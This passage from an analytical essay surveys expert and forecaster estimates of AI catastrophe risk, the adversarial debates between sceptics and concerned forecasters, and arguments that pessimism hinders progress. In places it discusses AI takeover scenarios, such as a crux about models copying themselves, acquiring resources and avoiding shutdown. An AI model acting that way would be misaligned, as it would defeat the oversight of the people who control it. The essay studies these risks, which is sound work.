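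A rough calculation gives similar totals for the deaths that rapid progress could cause and those it could prevent. Going from the slow world to the rapid one adds eight percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people, which comes to 64 million expected deaths. It also prevents about 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases by 2050, or about 58 million over the following fifty years. Both totals are minimums, because the catastrophe could kill everyone and the medical benefits would surely extend beyond three diseases. Two people could accept all of the panel's medians and still disagree about whether to hurry, because they differ on how far the real numbers exceed these minimums.

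*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, found that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Panel members also placed AI on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts considered level 8 the most likely for AI by 2040, with a probability of 35%, and gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35%.

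### What people who work on the risk expect

People who work on existential risk for a living give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a small summit for leaders in that field estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

The question covered every cause, not just AI, and people interpreted it differently. One attendee put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not be so bad. Another attributed most of the risk to events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

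Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted the field to put more money and effort into stopping people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. As a group, they leaned slightly towards putting less into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, almost entirely because of those who expected human-level AI later than the rest did. When they picked the kinds of work that most needed more resources, advocacy and policy were near the top. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14 options. People who think the danger is high evidently don't always think more alignment research is the best response.

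The sample drew criticism as soon as the results came out. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas, given them memos written by central figures in that group, polled them, and then presented the answers as the view of the field's leaders. Several of the memos had argued for prioritising the risk of people using AI to take over. The organisers accepted that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed, because many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading them.

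The same critic pointed out that the question about resources was ambiguous. Some people may have voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and had to rate something lower. That makes the slight lean against work on misaligned AI hard to interpret. The 25% fairly reflects the beliefs of a group of people worried enough about the subject to make a career of it, but it is weak evidence of what anyone else believes.

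### What AI researchers expect

Most AI researchers don't specialise in AI's dangers. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 replied. Their median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, though for one version of the question the median was 10%.

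*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Most of these researchers were unsure and belonged to neither of the camps that dominate the public argument.

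The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reported that about 35% wanted slower development, a similar share wanted it faster, and 27% were happy with the pace at the time. Three years later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have shifted that far, given how much the technology has changed, but the two surveys used different samples, which can also produce a gap of this size.

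AI Impacts ran its own survey again in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers, and the results came out in 2026.

### How wording and selection change the answer

Answers to the 2023 survey depended heavily on wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would become fully automatable by 2116. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. AI Impacts assigned the question variants at random, so differences between the people who answered can't explain much of the gap.

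*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a die to show how two reasonable questions can get different answers. Someone about to roll the die knows that one of its six sides has a star and that three others might. If asked how confident they are that a star will come up, they might reasonably say 1/6, because they know of only one star. But if asked whether a star *could* come up, they might say 4/6. The gap between the two answers measures their ignorance, which CSET argues is the main kind of uncertainty in AI risk. A single p(doom) doesn't show how much of it comes from evidence and how much from ignorance.

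Several researchers thought the 2023 survey pushed people towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part because the survey never specified how AI was supposed to kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, said that the list left out conferences on AI ethics and that busy senior people were less likely to reply. Critics also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from organisations in effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

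AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers many of these complaints. The survey invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have joined to register a fear of extinction. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. In the best check, respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried volunteers didn't produce the headline figure. It doesn't answer Dietterich, because these respondents saw the same questions as everyone else and may have given a small round number when asked about extinction.

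*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned. Respondents fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they can't.

People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about safety, and people who find the first few arguments silly stop reading. Worried people would therefore have read more than unconcerned people even if reading changed nobody's mind. The AI Impacts result is also evidence against the idea that the unconcerned would worry if they read more, since people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as the whole sample. But this evidence is weak, because a median can stay at 5% while many of the answers around it change.

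Another way to avoid leading people is to let them name the dangers themselves, as O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London did in a 2025 survey of AI researchers that was about 50% larger than the 2023 one. Open questions get around Dietterich's objection, but they measure what comes to mind first. Someone might think extinction has a 5% chance and not mention it because they are thinking of a more immediate concern. AI Impacts, which is not a neutral judge because it runs a rival survey, points out that only 4% of the people invited responded, against 15% for its own, and that the researchers apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers.

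Small differences between surveys therefore deserve little attention. But wording and selection cannot easily explain the largest differences, because those differences persist when people answer the same question after weeks of discussing it.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to test whether people with opposing views on the great dangers to humanity could persuade each other. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion over several months. They had an incentive both to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved others' predictions.

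*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview about the results with the institute's research director. The experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the superforecasters put it at 1%. Their estimates for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity were proportionally closer, at 20% and 9%.

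The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. This time it asked only about AI and chose people who disagreed much more. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, reports the results. Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two experts. The other 11, who were concerned about AI, were all experts, and the institute had found them through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

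For eight weeks in April and May 2023 they read background material, made forecasts and argued, both in writing and on video calls. Their main job was to look for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. These were the median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
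| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group lowered its estimate by five percentage points, and the sceptics raised theirs by 0.02 percentage points. The debate may have caused only part of these changes, because many participants said theirs had nothing to do with arguments made during the project. At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'.

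The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence against the idea that debate moved the groups little because participants didn't try very hard or didn't understand each other. Participants each put in between 25 and 100 hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, the median was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned. A reader of the results also noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's own account, which was that survival requires many things to go right. That is a big omission, since much of the disagreement about p(doom) is over whether survival or doom requires a long list of conditions to come true.

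### Why no single question could settle it

A good crux is a question on which the two groups expect different answers, and whose answer would bring their views closer together. The participants proposed many cruxes, but one of the best was expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by only 1.2 points.

METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all without human help. Karger recalled that the sceptics gave this a chance of around 1%. If it happened, their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, which they thought about 99% likely, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%. On average, they therefore expected their estimate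 to move by about 0.02 percentage points.

If METR did announce it, and everyone agreed about what the announcement meant, the gap could get wider. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, people should multiply their odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 1% has multiplied the odds by about ten. A concerned participant who starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and does the same ends up at odds of 10 to 3, or 77%. The gap between them would grow from 25 percentage points to 76, even though both had responded to the same evidence in the same way. Reassuring evidence would narrow the gap. Dividing both starting odds by ten would bring the concerned participant down to about 3% and leave the sceptic close to zero.

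This helps explain why debate moved the participants so little. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs, and know each other's current estimates and each other's rationality, can't go on disagreeing. The participants knew each other's estimates and still disagreed, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must not have held. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is especially doubtful in practice.

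The institute's account of the participants' worldviews supports that diagnosis. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. The groups' best cruxes differed accordingly, and much of the evidence that would have been informative to one group would not have moved the other. The concerned group's cruxes tended to be about how well alignment research was going, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems that had visibly sought power in harmful ways.

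Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Following well-informed colleagues can be sensible, but a group whose members all wait for one another will change its views slowly.

### A disagreement about when

The groups came closest on the question with the longest time horizon, giving chances of 30% and 40% that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, whether through extinction, a large fall in population or a collapse in well-being. They also agreed almost exactly that AI would surpass humans at most economically useful mental work by 2100. But the sceptics expected AI to take another three and a half centuries to replace humans as the main force in the world.

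In her interview with Karger, Rodriguez responded that the sceptics weren't confident that things would go well and just thought disaster would take longer to arrive. She took this to mean that both groups should favour many of the same precautions, even if only one thinks they are urgent.

She is partly right. The thousand-year question covers more time than the original and also counts more outcomes. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.7% of it would fall before 2100, more than twenty times the 0.12% chance they give an existential catastrophe by then. So they expect the danger to come mostly later, or most of the harm to stop short of an existential catastrophe, and probably both. Someone who expects a serious but survivable harm in the 2300s has good reason to support research on AI safety but much less reason to support an emergency treaty now.

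One reader suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, which takes more steps than pointing out that it never has. Another reader replied that this was probably true, but that the outcome still counted against the group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. The second reader added that safety researchers have a personal stake in being right, since that would make them among the most important people in history.

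The failure to persuade the sceptics is some evidence against the case for AI risk, but the institute had chosen participants who strongly disagreed. A superforecaster who already accepted that case wouldn't have been among the sceptics.

Scholars who collaborate with their opponents on other subjects also often change their views little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Participants rarely abandoned their original theory, but often understood better where it applied.

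### Who has been right so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the predictions. Superforecasters and experts had both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

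The experts were about as accurate as the other group across all 38 questions, which included climate technology and weapons. Both groups expected clean technology to advance faster than it did. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Predicting little change works well for most subjects, but it worked badly for AI.

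AI has continued to exceed most predictions since then. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found the largest errors among superforecasters and the public. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

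AI researchers were the furthest off. In the December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given a result like OpenAI's only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

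Some people did expect too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks highly publicized predictions, and four of the five it had settled by September were wrong, including Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. The fifth, about the Olympiad gold medal, was correct.

This conflicts with Todd's review less than it seems, because the Ledger's five are headline claims, mostly by famous people, while Todd looked mainly at numerical forecasts by large groups. Todd also found that company leaders were a little too optimistic, and suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Forecasts of slow economic effects have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there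 hasn't been one.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that ends in human extinction in one of its versions, also predicted slightly faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Revenue grew slightly faster than they expected. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

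### Why being right about progress isn't enough

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether accuracy in its tournament was related to views about AI risk. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, and both accurate and inaccurate forecasters held the full range of views about extinction. The people who had predicted AI progress best therefore didn't share a p(doom) that everyone else could adopt.

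Debate moves informed groups little partly because many people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe agree about the pace of progress. Accelerationists expected AI to improve very quickly, and *AI 2027* predicted the same. AI's rapid improvement is evidence for both views against people who thought it would stall, but it can't show which is right about the risk of catastrophe.

In the LEAP forecasts, the median expert gives a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts those figures and thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the past year has raised their chance of rapid progress to 80%, the risk becomes 8.4%. Anyone whose low estimate rested on AI developing slowly should make a similarly large change. But even moving from certainty that progress will be slow to certainty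 that it will be rapid would raise the risk only fivefold, while the two groups in the adversarial collaboration ended up about 170 times apart. Most of that gap must come from beliefs about what very capable AI would do and how well people would respond.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. If the concerned group's 20% risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, it would be about 0.3% a year. Someone who believed that in the spring of 2023 would have given humanity a 99% chance of getting through the next three and a half years, and a sceptic would have said almost 100%. These forecasts are too close for the outcome to favour either side.

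Events can still narrow disagreement over questions that they can settle. LEAP members first rated AI's likely impact in the summer of 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters did so again nine months later. The superforecasters' average started 0.36 points below the experts' on the ten-point scale. Both averages rose, and the gap shrank to 0.17. The movement was modest, since three-quarters of the participants stayed within a point of their first answer. This fits what the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had said, that demonstrations rather than arguments would change their minds.

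Most of the collaboration's short-term questions will have answers in 2030, as will another batch from the 2022 tournament. One of the tournament questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

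## The argument that pessimism gets in the way of solving problems

Optimists and pessimists are unlikely to agree on a p(doom) soon. Some optimists have an argument that seems to make the number matter less. They say that talk of catastrophe does harm of its own by discouraging work that would make AI go well. People who argue this way often run four claims together:

- Fear scares off investment that would make AI safer.
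- Gloom drives away people who could steer the technology.
- People don't build a good future that they haven't pictured.
- Delay costs lives that AI would save.

A person can accept any of these claims and reject the rest. For instance, the claim about delay could be true even if pessimism had never discouraged anyone.

### Whether fear scares off the right money

In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, complained on the podcast No Priors that 90% of the messaging about AI was doom and pessimism. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang critiques 'well respected people'* quotes him as saying that this was "scaring people from making investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful. He granted that doomers say many sensible things. According to TechSpot, he thought it "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely.

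Huang is right only if warnings reduce investment and the lost investment would have made AI safer. The industry shows little sign of being short of money. Nvidia's value reached $5 trillion in 2025, two years after the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Investors might have spent even more without the warnings.

Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* objects that Huang never explained how pouring more money into AI makes anyone safer. He could have answered in part that customers pay for systems that follow instructions and don't invent facts, so ordinary commercial investment makes AI somewhat safer as well as more useful. That investment does less to protect people who aren't customers or to prevent failures that nobody has seen yet.

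A warning can also direct money towards safety, which Bengio thinks gets far too little. Suppose an industry spends $100 billion a year, 2% of it on safety. If warnings scare off a tenth of the money but raise the safety share to 3%, spending on safety rises from $2 billion to $2.7 billion. If they scare off the same amount but the share stays at 2%, spending on safety falls to $1.8 billion, and Huang is right. A warning that names a specific failure and a way to test for it seems more likely to increase spending on safety than a general prediction of doom.

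Huang made a related argument about careers in an interview covered in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, May 2026). He said it would be "hurtful" if warnings persuaded graduates not to become software engineers and the United States turned out to need more of them than ever. Ma adds that data from the hiring site Indeed show demand for software engineers rising. Huang supports guard rails on AI, but he called it "ridiculous" to frighten people with claims that AI threatens humanity's existence or will eliminate half of entry-level jobs.

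This harm depends on the warnings being wrong. If programming jobs were about to disappear, graduates would be grateful to hear it. Huang therefore has to show that the forecast is false before he can blame it for the harm. His evidence is about jobs and has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone, or on what people do when they hear that it might.

Huang also suspects his opponents' motives. He asked why chief executives take end-of-the-world scenarios to governments, and suggested that the resulting regulations would suffocate startups. When a host asked whether he meant regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors, he said he didn't know. TechSpot traces part of the quarrel to May 2025, when Nvidia clashed with Anthropic, which wanted tighter American limits on exporting the advanced chips that Nvidia sells.

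Gizmodo accepts that regulatory capture is a real danger, but points out that Huang's fortune has grown by nearly $100 billion since the AI boom began. Executives on both sides stand to profit if people believe them. This is a good reason to distrust claims that only they can check, such as what their unreleased systems can do, but it doesn't refute arguments that anyone can examine.

### Whether gloom drives away people who could help

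In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025) make a more careful case. They begin with a long list of harms, including deepfakes, more precise and deadly warfare, and the exploitation of low-paid workers who label data. They mostly write about the need to reform how companies develop AI, but the scientists they meet are so negative about AI that audiences often ask them to speak for the optimists. Schneier and Sanders worry that people with the potential to guide AI will "view it as a lost cause and sit out that process".

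The evidence that scientists are gloomy about AI is reasonable. In a 2023 survey of 232 scientists by researchers at Arizona State University, concern about generative AI in daily life outweighed excitement by nearly three to one. By contrast, the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have positive effects on society. The two surveys used different questions, and neither shows that gloomy scientists withdraw from the field. Worry has also drawn people into it, including some who founded AI companies because they were worried.

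If Schneier and Sanders are right, though, pessimists should be the most alarmed. Suppose 100 people have some say over how AI develops, and 40 of them are worried about it. If half of the worried people despair and leave, 20 remain among 80, and their share falls from 40% to 25%. The people still making decisions are then more optimistic on average and less likely to object, so those who left have given more control to people they disagree with.

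Some of those who leave will reply that refusing to take part is also a way to influence what gets built. It can be, when the people who refuse are hard to replace or say publicly why they left, but a scientist who quietly loses interest has neither kind of influence.

Schneier and Sanders object to fatalism, but they don't ask anyone to stop warning about AI. They want scientists to push the industry towards better ethical standards, expose harmful uses, apply AI to problems in the communities they serve, and prepare universities and democratic institutions for its effects. They also want more attention for uses that already help, such as translation for indigenous African languages. Someone who expects AI to turn out badly could follow all of this advice.

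### Whether people have to picture a good future first

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, believes the long-term future belongs to optimists. He told Big Think that it is much harder to create a future people would like to live in "unless we can imagine it first". He thinks most visions of a high-tech world are dystopias in which robots take over. His favourite counterexample is *Star Trek*, whose hand-held communicator inspired people to make something similar and, in his view, led to the smartphone.

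Kelly calls the future he wants protopia, a world that improves by around 1% a year. Nobody would notice the change from year to year, but after 70 years the world would be twice as good. In *Over the long term, the future is decided by optimists*, on his website, Kelly (2026) describes his current project as a set of scenarios for the next hundred years in a world full of AI and genetic engineering that he would want to live in.

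He says only that building without a picture is harder, which is easier to defend than saying it is impossible. But his *Star Trek* example doesn't transfer well to superintelligence. An engineer can work out roughly what to make from a drawing of a communicator, but can't work out how to align a superintelligence from a picture of people living happily alongside one.

Another of Kelly's examples fits AI better. He spent time with Amish communities in the United States and found that they choose technologies by asking whether each one will keep the community together. They have been slow to accept mobile phones, but are accepting them because phones meet that criterion. The Amish use their picture of a good life as a standard for deciding which technologies to accept and which to reject.

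Vivid pictures can also mislead. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How to Think about Progress* describes "horizon bias", the tendency to believe that anything we can imagine doing with technology is almost within reach. Someone with this bias may support an ambitious project and then neglect the dull work it needs, because success already feels close.

Engineers also need to imagine failure, because a designer can't decide how strong an aircraft's wing should be without thinking about what would snap it off. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies and calls himself a techno-optimist, uses aviation to criticise Andreessen's manifesto for leaving this out. In *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*, he points out that airworthiness rules keep planes "unbelievably safe". For him, optimism means recognising the risks and working on them rather than declaring a good future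 inevitable.

Kelly would probably agree, since he compares optimism to a car's engine and pessimism to its brakes, and says a driver needs both to steer. But unlike the pessimists, he thinks the remedy for problems caused by AI is better AI, and that stopping AI is a mistake. This is sound advice for any failure that people survive and learn from, but the pessimists mainly fear a failure that leaves nobody able to build better AI.

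### What a delay would cost

The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause dismayed Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had co-founded the Google Brain research team. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) wrote that "doomsayers" had done a much better job than optimists of shaping the public story about AI. He acknowledged that AI had problems, including bias, lost jobs and concentrated power, but argued that fear of runaway AI distracts people from them, discourages individuals and slows progress that would do a lot of good. He also called this fear another form of hype, because it leads people to overestimate what AI can do.

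The complaint about hype has held up least well. Most forecasters in 2023 underestimated how capable AI would become, so a reader who accepted the doomsayers' view of its capabilities would have made better predictions than one who trusted the sceptics. The complaint about distraction is harder to judge, because it depends on whether attention to one risk reduces attention to others or adds to the total.

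Ng also thought that a pause would slow valuable innovation and do little good, since six months is short in a process that takes decades. These views are consistent, even though six months may also seem too short to matter for innovation, because people lose the benefits of AI on every day of a delay, whereas the gain in safety depends on what researchers do with the time. Ng doubted that a voluntary pause would happen, and thought that governments would do more damage by imposing one.

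Seven months later, Andreessen argued against delay more starkly. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that preventable deaths caused this way are "a form of murder". He expects AI to help prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, among many other causes. He also lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names of what he calls a six-decade campaign to demoralise society.

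Critics replied that Andreessen had counted only the deaths that slowing AI would cause. Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could end, and whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown in medical AI. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, another response, points out that he does not condemn deaths caused by a lack of oversight as harshly.

A rough calculation can include both kinds of death. Delaying AI by a year costs about one year's worth of the lives it would eventually save. In return, the delay might lower the chance that AI kills everyone. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers that chance by at least these amounts:

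| Deaths a year that AI would eventually prevent | Reduction in extinction risk that makes a one-year delay break even |
|---|---|
| 1.15 million (the earlier estimate for tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria) | 0.014 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.12 percentage points |
| 60 million (roughly all deaths in the world) | 0.73 percentage points |

The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate put the risk at 20%. At that level, removing a twentieth of the risk would be more than enough to justify a one-year delay, even if AI would go on to abolish death. The sceptics in that debate put the risk at 0.12%. If they expect AI to prevent more than ten million deaths a year, they should oppose the delay even if it removed the risk completely. Whether the claim about delay is right therefore depends on p(doom) and on how much of that risk a delay would remove.

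Andreessen's argument is stronger on nuclear power. He says the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until people have shown it is safe, stopped the United States from building hundreds of reactors, and he calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. Power stations burned coal instead, and its smoke kills people every year, though these deaths are easy to overlook because no single accident causes them. But, as Marcus notes, the manifesto mentions neither Chernobyl nor the threat of nuclear war. Too much caution about reactors does not make caution about bombs unreasonable, so Andreessen would have to explain why advanced AI is more like a reactor than a bomb.

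Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" ends with a line he credits to the physicist David Deutsch, about a duty to be optimistic because the future is open. This is active optimism, which assumes that the outcome depends on what people do. It conflicts with an earlier passage in which markets and technology drive an upward spiral that never ends. If the spiral can't stop, it will continue whether or not anyone is optimistic.

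### Soluble problems and deadlines

In an interview with Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch defined optimism more precisely, as the proposition that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, which people can gain through reason and science. Only the laws of physics set a limit. He also expects progress to continue, but treats that as a separate belief. He worried about people with evil ideologies having weapons of mass destruction, and complained that nobody had a plan for defending against them.

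If Deutsch is right, alignment is soluble unless the laws of physics forbid it, so it would be a mistake to give up on the grounds that the problem has no answer. But his principle puts no limit on how long finding the answer will take. If researchers would need until 2060 to learn how to align a superintelligence and a company builds one in 2035, the solution would come too late. Many pessimists think alignment is soluble but won't be solved soon enough, which is why they want more time.

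Jason Crawford, who founded an institute that studies the history of progress, wrote in 2021 that people should be "fundamentally neither optimists nor pessimists, but solutionists" (reproduced on his blog, The Roots of Progress). By solutionism he means admitting that a problem is real and trying to solve it. In *Blind optimism is not a cure for blind pessimism*, a chapter of a later book, he argues that complacency and defeatism both lead to passivity, and supports this with two warnings about famine.

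In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told a large audience in Bristol that Europe was in "deadly peril" of running out of wheat. He calculated that, at the yields of the time, population would outgrow the supply after 1931. Farmers could postpone this by raising yields from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre, but they would need 12 million tons of nitrate fertiliser a year, ten times what Chile, the only large source, was exporting. Crookes asked chemists to find a way of turning nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, into fertiliser, and he sketched a method that used electricity.

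By 1913 Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had an industrial process that made ammonia from nitrogen in the air. It supplied 36% of the world's nitrogen fertiliser by 1925 and supplies over 99% today.

Paul and Anne Ehrlich gave the other warning in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which opens by declaring that the battle to feed humanity "is over". They predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Since they saw no way to grow enough food, they called for population control, compulsory if necessary. Meanwhile, the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had more than tripled Mexican wheat yields, and his varieties were spreading through India and Pakistan. The famines the Ehrlichs had predicted did not happen.

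Crookes is a good example of how a frightening forecast can help, because he gave his reasons in numbers that critics could check and named a remedy. But Crawford doesn't show that the speech caused the invention, and chemists had plenty of other reasons to want cheap nitrates. The record harvest of 1931 also owed a lot to tractors and hardier wheat, which neither Crookes nor his critics had foreseen.

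The Ehrlichs' fatalism doesn't seem to have slowed Borlaug, who was already at work and who himself warned about the "Population Monster" when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize. Crawford instead blames it for coercive population control, which people supported because they thought the better solution, growing more food, was impossible. India sterilised more than eight million men and women in 1975 alone.

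Crawford chose his two cases to make his point, so we can't tell from them how warnings usually turn out. Farmers can also correct a mistake and try again, which might not be possible with superintelligence. When Borlaug's wheat grew so tall that it fell over, he bred a shorter kind and planted again the next season.

### How much effort is worth at different odds

A simple model with hypothetical numbers shows when low odds should discourage people. If the chance of success is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose each unit of effort raises the log-odds by 0.1, which multiplies the odds by about 1.105.

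| Chance of success before | Chance after one unit of effort | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.50 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 0.86 |
| 99% | 99.1% | 0.09 |

In this model, the same effort is worth about 25 times as much at even odds as at either extreme. Someone who is almost sure of disaster therefore has about as little reason to work on the problem as someone who is almost sure of success. Optimists who complain that pessimism is demotivating rarely mention that reassurance can be too. Belrose and Pope put the chance of an AI takeover at 1%, and a person who agrees with them gains 0.09 points from a unit of effort. A person who gives humanity only a 5% chance gains 0.5 points, more than five times as much.

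How much each unit of effort achieves also matters. Suppose one person puts the chance of success at 50% but thinks the outcome depends mostly on luck, so that a unit of effort raises the log-odds by only 0.02. By their estimate, that unit raises the chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. Another person puts the chance at 10% and thinks the unit raises the log-odds by the full 0.1. By their estimate, it raises the chance by 0.94 percentage points, which gives the more pessimistic person nearly twice as much reason to work.

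The model treats humanity's chances and the effect of effort as separate, but beliefs about the two usually go together. Most people who give humanity a 1% chance do so because they think alignment is extremely hard, so they probably also think that a unit of effort adds less than 0.1. That makes despair more reasonable than it looks in the table. Still, with 8.2 billion lives at stake, even a tenth of a percentage point comes to about eight million expected lives. A perfectly calm person would keep working at those odds, but experiments on motivation are needed to show whether real people do.

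### "Death with dignity"

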